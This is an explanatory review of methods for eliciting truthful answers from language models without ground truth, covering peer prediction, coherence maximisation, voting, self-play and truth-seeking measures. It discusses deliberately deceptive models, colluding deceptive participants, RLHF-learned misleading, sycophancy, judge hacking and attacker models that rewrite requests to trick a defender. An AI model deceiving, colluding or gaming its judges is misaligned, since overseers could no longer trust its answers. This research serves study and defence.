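Suppose 80% of a city's restaurants are good. People enjoy 90% of their meals at good restaurants and 40% at bad ones. Ann and Ben eat at the same restaurant on different days. If Ann enjoyed her meal, there is an 85% chance that Ben enjoyed his. If she didn't, the chance is 60%, because the restaurant is then more likely to be bad.

An organiser who knows these figures asks Ann whether she enjoyed her meal. If she says yes, the organiser records an 85% forecast that Ben will also say yes. If she says no, the forecast is 60%. Once Ben has answered, the organiser scores Ann by the Brier loss on the forecast. The table gives her expected loss if Ben is honest.

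| Ann's meal | She says yes | She says no |
|---|---|---|
| She enjoyed it | 0.128 | 0.190 |
| She didn't enjoy it | 0.303 | 0.240 |

Ann does best by telling the truth in both cases, and so does Ben. So honest reporting is an equilibrium, which means neither gains by changing strategy alone. Paying them for agreeing would fail here. Even after a bad meal, Ann thinks Ben probably enjoyed his, so she would say yes.

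But always saying yes is also an equilibrium. If both do so, Ann's loss is 0.15², or 0.0225, and switching to no would raise it to 0.16. Her loss is also lower than the average of 0.15 under honesty, but the organiser can no longer learn anything about the restaurant from her answers. A training algorithm that maximises reward could easily reach this equilibrium, much as majority-vote training led a model to give the same answer to every problem.

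The organiser also has to know how people's experiences are related. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, replaces that knowledge with a second question: what share of people will give each answer? People earn money for accurate predictions, and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The second payment is

log(actual share of the answer / average predicted share).

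Suppose many people ate at Ann's restaurant. After a bad meal, she expects 40% of them to say no. But she also expects most of them to have enjoyed their meals and to predict that only 15% will say no, so she expects the average prediction to be 25%. She therefore expects "no" to be surprisingly common and does best by saying it.

### Peer prediction between language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to language models. In slides about the paper, Qiu and colleagues explain the intuition with a problem from the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance test. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3. How many times does it rotate? The obvious answer is 3, but the correct answer is 4, and even the person who set the problem got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that most people will say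 3, but someone who thinks it is 3 has no reason to expect anyone to say 4.

Their method works like this:

1. Several models, the participants, answer a question independently.
2. One participant becomes the source and another the target. A separate model, the expert, calculates how probable the target's answer is, with and without seeing the source's answer. It also sees a few earlier questions and answers, which show how the participants tend to respond.
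3. The source earns log(probability with its answer) − log(probability without it).
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for every pair of participants and every expert, and each participant's rewards are added up.

In the restaurant example, Ben says yes 80% of the time overall and 85% of the time when Ann does. If both say yes, Ann earns log₂(0.85/0.80), or about 0.09. Ben says no 20% of the time overall and 40% of the time when Ann does. If both say no, she earns log₂(0.40/0.20), or 1, because agreement on a rare answer is more informative. If both answer honestly, Ann earns 0.04 on average.

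If they always say yes, an expert that has learned this will predict "yes" with certainty whether or not it sees Ann's answer, so her reward is zero. This removes the advantage of uninformative answers. But an expert that still used the old probabilities would give her a reward of 0.09 every time, more than twice the honest average. If both always said the opposite of what they thought, an expert that had learned their code would give them 0.04, the same as for honest answers.

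Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. They assume that all the models start with the same probabilities and that the experts calculate correctly. Honest reporting means giving one's own answer, which may be wrong.

A second theorem drops the assumption of shared probabilities, provided that there are enough models and their disagreements are limited. It guarantees approximate honesty if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

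(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

Here I₀ limits how strongly one answer can bear on another, and L₀ limits how far two models' probabilities for an answer can differ, both on a logarithmic scale. The number of possible answers is |A|, ε is how much a model could still gain by lying, and δ is the chance the guarantee fails. For a four-option question with I₀ and L₀ both 1, ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the experiments used only a handful, so the theorem doesn't explain their results.

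### Recovering lost accuracy

Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to restore its accuracy using peer prediction. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM, which has 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as each participant. The researchers formed 120,000 pairs, each containing a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question, and trained the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring one. They had known answers to all the questions but used them only to measure accuracy.

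This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on direct ratings of the answers from SmolLM or a 7-billion-parameter model.

However, this experiment gives no evidence that peer prediction can make a model more truthful than it was originally, and self-play would need to keep improving a model beyond its starting point. The Llama model could answer many of these questions before the researchers trained it to deceive, so it may only have had to stop deceiving. Qiu and colleagues note that peer-prediction training had little effect on an ordinary Llama.

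### The gap between expert and participants

More surprisingly, peer prediction resisted deception better when the participants were much stronger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive copies of models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using experts with 135 million to 7 billion. Direct ratings did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times larger than the judge, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times larger than the expert. The trend also appeared with a model that had learned from ordinary RLHF to mislead people, without being instructed to deceive.

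Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A juror who can't work out the answer alone has to rely heavily on the informant, so an honest informant helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of damage. Their rewards therefore differ more than they would with a juror who could work out the answer alone and had little use for an informant.

The trend is not uniform, though. Across 36 pairings of experts and participants, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. The highest share came from an expert several times larger than the participants.

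Detecting deception is also easier than detecting mistakes. The next table shows how the rewards and direct ratings correlated with whether answers were correct. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and a negative one means wrong answers tended to score higher.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
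| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with right-or-wrong outcomes are usually low, so the sign of each correlation matters more than its size. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction slightly favoured wrong answers, while a judge performed best at that size. Spending more compute on the expert can therefore make the reward worse. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing candidates on a few tasks with known answers, so the method still needs some outside check.

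The correlation between average reward and average accuracy also depended on the subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction thus worked well in mathematics, where developers often have other ways to check answers, but badly on the factual questions for which they might most want it.

Two problems from the restaurant example, collusion and private information, also remain. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the rewards favoured deception when two or more participants were deceptive. Results were better with a smaller expert, but mixed when three of the four deceived. And if Ann knows something that has no bearing on anyone else's answer, she gets no reward for reporting it. Qiu and colleagues propose using large, varied groups to address both problems, though the slides describe this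 as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

### Internal coherence maximisation

A developer can also look for answers that fit together within one model, rather than comparing several models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of this called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). The method is based on the idea that a model already has some concept of a true claim or a correct solution after its initial training on text, so developers only need to draw it out.

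ICM takes a set of unlabelled examples, such as claims that may be true or false, and searches for the labels that give the highest score:

U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of logical clashes.

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, P is the probability the model assigns to that label, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high if the model can predict each label from the others.

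Suppose the claims 7 + 5 = 12, 7 + 5 = 13, 9 + 4 = 13 and 9 + 4 = 12 are labelled true, false, true and false. A model that has learned arithmetic can predict any one label from the other three, perhaps with probability 0.9. If the last two labels are swapped, no simple idea connects the four, so the probabilities will be lower. Labelling every claim true makes each label even more predictable, perhaps with probability 0.99, but it implies that 7 + 5 equals both 12 and 13.

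With α at 50, which is where Wen and colleagues start, the correct labels score 200 × ln 0.9, or about −21. Labelling every claim true scores about −6, even after subtracting 4 for the two clashes, which the formula counts twice each. The penalty alone may therefore be too weak, so ICM also repairs clashes directly. The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
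2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely in light of the rest.
3. If this creates a clash, try the consistent combinations of labels for the two examples involved and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), where T falls during the search.
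5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then train the model on the finished labels.

Step 4 lets the search escape a poor set of labels early on. With the researchers' settings, the search initially keeps about 61% of changes that lower the score by 5, but only about 1% after 2,560 steps.

### What ICM recovered and where it failed

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The table gives the models' accuracy after training on labels from different sources. In the third row, the reference labels are ordinary human judgements instead of known answers.

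| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer with a misconception, so ICM can do more than repeat popular beliefs. On the blog posts, human annotators were right only 60% of the time. An earlier method that relied on logical consistency alone reached 63% on TruthfulQA, because many features of a text besides its truth can satisfy simple logical rules. Predictability therefore seems to have mattered more than logical consistency.

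The researchers also used ICM to train a reward model for a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, so they are only indirect evidence of truthfulness.

ICM can find a concept only if it is prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than chance at predicting this person's choices, because mentioning the sun has little to do with how the model rates poems. Without the consistency rules, ICM nearly always gave the same label to every example in the comparison of helpful replies.

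In another test, training on ICM's labels worked better than training on labels with the same number of randomly placed errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels match the model's own understanding better. If so, the errors in those labels also reflect the model's misunderstandings, and training on the labels is unlikely to correct them.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of ICM, debate and bootstrapping (in which a model repeatedly learns from its own labels) as ways of making a model's behaviour more coherent by the standards of its original training. On this view, no one has to supply labels for the new task, but the information still comes from the text the model learned from.

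### Asking many models the same question

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement can substitute for checking. They described the work in *Consensus is Not Verification* and presented it at the ICML conference in July as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. Five models with 4 to 235 billion parameters answered yes-or-no questions 25 times each, and the researchers tried several ways of combining the answers.

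The surprisingly popular rule comes from the same idea as the Bayesian truth serum. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predict that 95% will agree. The other 20% know that it is Harrisburg, but predict that 80% will say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is then 92%, but only 80% choose it, so the rule correctly picks Harrisburg. It works because the informed minority knows about the common mistake.

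The table gives the results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B.

| Questions | Average single answer | Majority of 25 | Votes weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions (35) | 21.4% | 20.2% | 14.6% | 25.4% |
| BoolQ, factual questions (100) | 69.9% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 72.1% |
| Com2Sense, whether an everyday scenario makes sense (100) | 75.6% | 77.1% | 72.2% | 75.3% |
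| Predict-the-Future, later events (100) | 51.8% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 52.0% |

No method helped consistently, and the other models' results were similarly mixed. Some of the Com2Sense figures look unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B's single answers were right 65% of the time, but its majority answer was right only 41% of the time. Such a gap would require closely split votes on most questions, yet the models' majority answers on this test hardly ever changed when the researchers varied the randomness of sampling.

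Voting was also unlikely to help on some of the tests. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions selected because leading models got them wrong, and the models knew almost nothing about the future events. With only 100 questions per set, a gain of a few points would be hard to detect. The results show that polling is an unreliable way to find the truth, but they don't rule out a modest benefit.

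The models were much better at predicting how other models would answer than at judging which answers were true. Their stated confidence also tracked agreement nearly as closely as it tracked accuracy. This is a problem for peer prediction because when two models share a bias, one model's answer can help an expert predict the other's, even if the bias has nothing to do with the truth. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that different models gave related outputs even when responding to random strings, which have no correct answer.

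### How shared errors defeat a majority vote

Suppose voters answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and each voter is right 70% of the time on average. How much a majority vote helps depends on whether the voters tend to make mistakes on the same questions. The table compares three cases in which votes on any one question are independent.

| Each voter's chance of being right | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters |
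|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 70% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 80% on 80 questions, 30% on the other 20 | 70% | 81% | 80% |
| 90% on 60 questions, 40% on the other 40 | 70% | 70% | 61% |

In the first case, more votes cancel the errors. In the other two, some questions mislead most voters, so accuracy approaches the share of questions that don't, which is 80% in one case and 60% in the other.

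*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) estimates how many independent votes N correlated votes are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two voters' chances of being right. In the second case, ρ is about 0.19, so 101 votes are worth about five. Even an unlimited number would be worth little more.

Using different models helps only if their errors differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so using better models won't necessarily make the errors more independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, an October 2026 benchmark study, the models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right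 on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the votes alone didn't show which one.

Longer reasoning doesn't solve this either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with and without reasoning. Reasoning made mistakes less common but made the remaining ones more alike. None of the seven methods tested for weighting votes by confidence reliably beat a plain majority vote.

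### The falsehoods that coherence can expose

Coherence is most useful against a falsehood that conflicts with other things a model has learned. A wrong sum contradicts the rest of arithmetic, and many popular misconceptions contradict facts that appear elsewhere in the training text. Comparing models can also expose one model's random mistakes, or a lie the others don't share. A truth that only a minority knows can sometimes prevail too, if the minority understands why the others are wrong.

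An isolated falsehood, such as an invented birthday, is much harder to catch because it probably doesn't contradict anything else the model has learned. If the model always gives the same wrong date, rewarding coherence can't correct it.

Coherence also cannot reliably expose a mistake that fits a consistent set of beliefs. Suppose several models learned medicine only from textbooks that gave stress as the cause of stomach ulcers. ICM would probably label the bacterial explanation false, because it fits badly with everything else in the books. Under peer prediction, a model that answered "stress" would receive almost no reward, since the expert would already predict that answer. But a model that answered "bacteria" could receive a negative reward if its answer lowered the probability the expert gave to the others answering "stress". To correct the mistake, the models would need new evidence,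 such as the results of treating patients with antibiotics.

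## Whether truthfulness learned in one domain carries over to others

The adjudicators that are hardest to fool cover only games, mathematics and code. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, surveyed research on self-play for language models and found it concentrated in domains where software can verify the answers. No program can check whether a policy is wise or a philosophical argument is sound. *Operationalizing Truth-Seeking in AI*, a series of posts from an Anthropic Fellows project, starts from the observation that models could do mathematics, write code and review literature, but could not do good philosophy or good theoretical AI alignment research.

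This would matter less if training on questions that are easy to check also made a model more truthful about everything else. Some things are more likely to carry over than others. Practice at mathematics might teach a model to check its work, which would also help with a medical question, but it can't teach the model which bacteria live in the stomach. A model could also become better at reasoning without becoming more likely to express uncertainty.

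### What language models learn from games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play three zero-sum games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game, and three-card Kuhn poker. The models reasoned in writing before each move, and their reward depended only on who won. The researchers then tested the models on eight tasks unrelated to the games, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table gives average scores on the eight tests.

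| Model | Before training | Imitating games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points. The last two models, which had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Part of the larger gains may come from learning to set out reasoning and answers properly, as with R-Zero. But imitating games should teach that too, and it helped less, so self-play probably added something else. Poker alone took the smallest model to 43.4%.

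The opponent also had to keep improving. When a model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its test scores improved less than with self-play. The researchers think the model had found weaknesses in its opponent to exploit and had stopped learning to reason.

GPT-4.1 labelled the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions to identify what carried over. Late in training, the model worked through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which makes sense because few mathematics problems call for it. The same habits appear in both games and mathematics, but the labels don't show that these habits caused the higher scores.

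These gains are in accuracy, and none of the eight tests measures calibration. The games don't reward truthfulness, since bluffing is good strategy in poker. Training on all three games raised a model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash at Truth and Deception, a game it had never practised, from 49.6% to 84.0%. Some of that rise may reflect a better grasp of how to play games in general. Still, the same training can evidently make a model better at both mathematics and a game that involves misleading someone.

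Self-play for safety is closer to the questions people ask chatbots. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites requests to trick the defender into giving a harmful answer or refusing a harmless request. A separate model judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused. On one set of adversarial requests, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 30.3% to 17.9%.

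However, none of those three judgements concerns truth. If someone asks what causes stomach ulcers, the defender earns the same reward for answering "stress" as for answering "bacteria". The researchers used TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but only as one of several checks that the model had kept its general abilities. They would count an unchanged score as a success, and it would be little evidence of what self-play could do if truth were the goal.

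### Learning to predict without any data

SPIRAL starts with models pretrained on a large amount of human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) also remove the human text. They start with two small models with random parameters, a generator (the proposer) and a learner (the solver).

1. The generator writes short programs in a tiny programming language that can, in principle, express any computation.
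2. A computer runs each program, which outputs a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255).
3. The learner predicts each byte from the ones before it, and training raises the probability it gives to the actual byte.
4. The generator earns a reward for programs that give the learner something useful to learn.

The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for hard-to-predict sequences, but a program can make any sequence hard to predict by adding random bytes, much as a proposer in forecasting could ask about coin tosses. They instead compare how a new sequence would change the learner's parameters with how those parameters have moved over the second half of training so far. The reward is high if the two changes line up. A sequence the learner has mastered would hardly change its parameters, and noise should change them in unrelated directions.

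They then tested the learner on text, images, speech, music, DNA and code, none of which it had trained on. The loss is the logarithmic score, measured in bits per byte, and giving all 256 bytes equal probability costs 8 bits. As compute C grew, the loss on each kind of data followed a curve of the form

L = E + A × C^(−α),

where E is a floor that more compute does not lower. For web text, α was 0.123, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Published values for models that train directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. Self-play isn't therefore a better way to learn text, because its floor is higher.

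The next table compares learners with one million parameters. In the last column, the programs were random instead of coming from a trained generator.

| Test data | Loss after self-play | Loss with random programs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.22 | 7.94 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Formal proofs | 3.38 | 7.39 |
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

A loss of 5.34 means giving the correct byte a probability of about 1 in 40 on a geometric average, which is far better than the 1 in 256 of uniform guessing but much too low to write a sentence. The last row, for random bytes, is relevant to calibration. Random bytes can't be predicted, so the best possible loss is 8, and the learner came very close to it by not being confident. When the researchers reversed the generator's reward, the loss on random bytes was 10.57, which a model can reach only by being confident and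 wrong. This is only weak evidence that calibration carries over, because programs in this language can output random bytes, so the learner had probably practised on some.

### Why self-play can't supply facts

Programs and natural data share patterns such as repetition and nesting. If a document mentions Harrisburg twice, a learner trained on many programs that copy earlier output can predict most of the letters of the second mention. But it can't learn from those programs that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, because the generator would have produced the same programs if the capital were Philadelphia. By the definition of truth-tracking used here, the learner's answers about capitals can't track the truth, however much compute it gets.

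Cowsik and colleagues express this as a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ.

N is the number of parameters, D_u is the amount of universal structure in the training data (patterns that many processes share), and D_c is the amount of contingent information (facts about a particular world). E, A, C and α differ from those in the first formula. Self-play can increase D_u but not D_c, so the term with D_c stays the same and becomes part of the higher floor. The formula is an interpretation that fits the curves, and nobody has measured the two kinds of information separately.

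The learner can still use facts it is given. After about eight examples of adding two numbers, it could add new pairs, although it had never trained on the task in that form. Self-play may also reduce the amount of real data needed. A 24-million-parameter model later trained on sound recordings needed 320 million tokens to converge after self-play, compared with 496 million from a random start, though the difference in loss had narrowed considerably by the end.

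All of these models have fewer than 25 million parameters. The researchers used the loss on text and DNA to choose their training settings, so human data influenced the results slightly. Sequences from random grammars, a simpler kind of artificial data that people designed to resemble language, worked better than self-play for text and code but worse for images, music and speech.

### Seven ways of not seeking the truth

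Tianyi Qiu's *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* tests more directly whether truth-seeking (challenging one's own beliefs through reasoning) carries over. Because truth-seeking is hard to measure, Qiu lists seven ways to fail at it and looks for a way to measure each.

| Failure | What the model does | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing confusion | Gives technical detail but skips over gaps in the concepts | A language-model judge |
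| Over-optimising for acceptability | Avoids relevant facts that might offend | The same judge |
| Parroting common wisdom | Applies familiar ideas even where they hardly fit | The same judge |
| Confirmation bias | Reasons its way towards what it already believed | How well its starting belief predicts the change in belief |
| Latent sycophancy | Reasons worse when the user favours an answer | Reasoning with and without the user's opinion |
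| Inconsistent beliefs | Gives answers that don't fit together | How well another model can predict each answer from the rest |
| Unverifiability | Writes too vaguely to be wrong | Whether its answer helps another model predict web search results |

The judge for the first three failures uses a debate, and it did best of about a dozen designs. After calibration on three human-labelled examples, its scores correlated at 0.595 with human ratings on difficult conceptual questions. Qiu warns that the correlation might not hold if a model were trained to get high scores from the judge.

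Testing a model for confirmation bias doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Suppose that after reasoning about a claim, a model's confidence usually rises from 70% to 80%, or falls from 30% to 20%. Its starting confidence then predicts which way it will move. If a model weighs evidence properly, its confidence should on average end where it started, because a model that expects to reach 80% should already be at 80%. Qiu reports that models with more of this bias do worse at forecasting and at reviewing academic papers.

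In the sycophancy test, the user supported a false answer that was easy to justify, but gave no reason for it. Models then became less likely to mention opposing considerations that were harder to think of. Qiu did not rule out that the models had thought of these without writing them down.

The consistency measure extends the one in internal coherence maximisation from yes-or-no labels to free text. It correlates strongly with a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare replies from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Because these ratings reflect preference, the correlation is weaker support than a correlation with accuracy would be. The last measure failed because different predictor models gave conflicting results and the scores did not correlate with LMArena ratings.

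### Training on one measure and testing on another

Qiu trained models on some of these measures and tested them on others. About half the time, the training had no effect on the other measure or made it worse. No training made forecasts more accurate in these tests. Only two combinations showed significant transfer, both within a single domain. Training for consistency reduced confusion on conceptual questions, and training for accuracy made answers to forecasting questions more consistent.

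Qiu also compared accuracy at forecasting and at academic review under different system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Prompts that helped with one were no more likely to help with the other. This is weak evidence about training, because the comparison varied only the prompts, and their average Brier scores on forecasting differed little, all falling between 0.215 and 0.235. Even so, prompt design was the only method that worked reliably across the different failures.

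Three other methods worked in narrower ways. The first, reinforcement learning on forecasting questions with the Brier score as the reward, improved forecasts more than imitating examples did. It improved both the model's calibration and its resolution, which is its ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Imitation improved resolution less and made calibration worse. The Brier reward also made the model less likely to put acceptability ahead of truth on other questions. This is the study's clearest sign that a reward from real events can improve how a model handles questions with no known answer, but the reward affected only one of the failures, and the evidence comes from the language-model judge.

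The second method doesn't need to be given correct answers. The model answers a set of questions, then repeatedly answers each one again with all its other answers in the prompt. This favours answers that are consistent with each other. Like the first method, it reduced over-optimisation for acceptability, with signs of further improvement over more rounds, but it did not help with the other failures.

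For the third method, Qiu took human discussions of open questions, from sources such as a web forum where people try to change each other's minds, and listed the considerations people raised. The reward was the share of these that the model mentioned, so the model could disagree with people's conclusions or raise points they had missed without losing reward. Qiu reports very large improvements in other domains and on other measures. These may be consistent with the poor transfer elsewhere, because they came from much longer reasoning, and the model seemed to get better at thinking of considerations but not clearly better at judging them. A judge may also favor a longer list.

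Combining the two kinds of training worked poorly when the model first learned to think of considerations and then learned to weigh them using the Brier reward. Qiu does not explain why, and advises choosing one or the other depending on the use. If truth-seeking were a single skill, one would expect the gains from the two to add up.

Qiu describes the study as groundwork and cautions against treating it as conclusive. The code is available as TruthSeekingGym, so other researchers can check whether the results hold for other models. *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* describes the code as an early beta.

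### Loops for open-ended questions

If truth-seeking carries over this poorly, developers may have to train directly on open-ended questions, and they would need to find both the questions and a judge. Yu and colleagues measured both on a small scale.

In one experiment, several models each wrote 1,000 requests. Without examples to work from, DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of an estimated 12.0 distinct kinds of request and GPT-5.5 produced 11.1, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 produced fewer. Each model's requests concentrated on its own set of topics. With a whole set of 175 existing instructions as a guide, the figure rose to 29.1, higher than the 20.0 for the instructions themselves. A proposer without examples may therefore generate only a narrow range of practice questions, and better results on those need not carry over to other questions.

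One test of judges used 150 pairs of replies in which length, formatting or a confident tone might make the worse reply look better. Nine models had to pick the better reply. On average they were right between 36% and 54% of the time, so even the best did little better than a coin toss. With a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, they were right 64% to 84% of the time. The pairs were meant to be misleading, so a judge would do better on ordinary replies. But nobody was training a model to fool these judges, as a self-play loop would.

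## When more compute compounds the gains, and when the loop stalls

A self-play loop compounds its gains if each round makes the model better able to learn from the next. AlphaGo Zero kept improving for weeks, whereas R-Zero made most of its gain in one round and later got worse. The table compares the six kinds of loop on the properties most likely to explain such differences. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers that the adjudicator accepts as correct.

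| Loop | Adjudicator | False-accept rate | Speed and cost of feedback | Supply of new problems | Is confidence scored? | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Rules | Zero | Immediate and almost free | Unlimited, within one game | Yes, through the value | Blind spots that copies never exploit |
| Theorem proving | Proof checker | Close to zero for the formal statement | Automatic, but hard problems take many attempts | Unlimited, but useful ones are hard to find | No | Cluttered conjectures, mistranslated statements |
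| Self-made reasoning problems | Program run, document or majority vote | Close to zero for program runs, high for votes on hard questions | Automatic and cheap | Unlimited, but the answer keys can get worse | No | The same answer to every problem |
| Forecasting | Events | Close to zero if someone records the outcome correctly | Days to years, or immediate in backtests | Limited by the number of events | Yes | Overconfidence, leaked answers |
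| Debate | Human or model judge | Depends on the judge, and can rise during training | Several model calls per verdict | Any question that someone can pose | Not in the training experiments | Judge hacking |
| Peer prediction and consistency | Other models, or the model's other answers | High for errors that the models share | Several answers per question | Any question that someone can pose | No | Shared errors, collusion |

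The false-accept column is the hardest to fill in. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors by the programs and models that supply rewards. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a known one almost never pass a wrong answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of right ones, often because of notation. Tests for computer programs tend to make the opposite error, passing programs that are wrong. On MBPP, a widely used set of programming problems, the original tests passed 15% of the programs that more thorough tests rejected, though only about half of those programs were wrong. A language model checking answers to a set of mathematics problems passed 34% of the wrong ones.

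The share of wrong answers an adjudicator passes also depends on which model wrote them. One model that checked answers without an answer key passed 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a stronger model's. A rate measured before training may therefore be much too low by the end of training.

### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks how far a system can improve with no new information from outside. This is a position paper, so it offers arguments and no experiments. Schaul claims that an agent in such a closed system can master any desired capability if three conditions hold:

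1. **Feedback.** The feedback carries enough information to learn from, and it stays aligned with what an outside observer wants.
2. **Coverage.** The agent produces its own training data, and this data keeps covering everything the observer cares about.
3. **Scale.** The agent has enough capacity, compute and time.

The agent never receives the observer's judgement and has to learn from a stand-in, such as a reward function. Reinforcement learning can use this feedback to correct the agent's behaviour, but Schaul points out that it can't correct the feedback itself.

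Schaul's example is a system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The agent writes statements and proofs, a checker such as Lean verifies them, and the agent earns a point for each new proof of a statement from a given collection. It can also store intermediate results, but earns nothing for them directly. This removes the reward for cluttered conjectures, which Self-Guided Self-Play needed a Guide to discourage. However, an agent that could not find a new proof for any statement in the collection would get no feedback. He acknowledges that choosing mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback.

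In the table, game rules, proof checkers and program runs give feedback that is both informative and aligned, at least on the narrow question each one settles. Events also give aligned feedback, but it comes slowly, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. Debate and agreement give quick feedback, but training can make it misaligned by favouring whatever the judge or the other models wrongly accept.

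Coverage is a problem for every loop in the table. Forecasting covers events that resolve soon, and language-model proposers tend to concentrate on a few topics. KataGo had perfect feedback and a great deal of compute, yet it misjudged rings of stones that its copies never learned to attack. This flaw would not have shown up in games between copies of KataGo, so whether a loop has enough coverage depends on where people intend to use the model.

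Schaul treats scale as a temporary obstacle, because compute keeps getting cheaper and reinforcement learning has usually worked once it had enough compute. But more compute can't make an election happen sooner, and extra rounds of R-Zero gave the solver harder questions with less accurate answer keys. Even a closed system that met all three conditions couldn't work out who won last week's election. It could get such facts from events or documents, but then it would no longer be closed.

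Schaul proposes widening coverage by training on many narrow "language games", each with its own rules and a reliable score. A "meta-critic" would decide which games were worth playing, possibly after seeing what the agent learned from them. Choosing games is easier than judging every answer. But the meta-critic would still need a way to tell whether the agent had improved at things that none of the games score, and the evidence so far is that truth-seeking transfers poorly between domains.

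### Why false accepts matter most on hard problems

As a hypothetical example, suppose an adjudicator passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The table shows what it would accept from 10,000 answers at four levels of difficulty.

| Share of the solver's answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
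| 60% | 5,700 | 400 | 93% |
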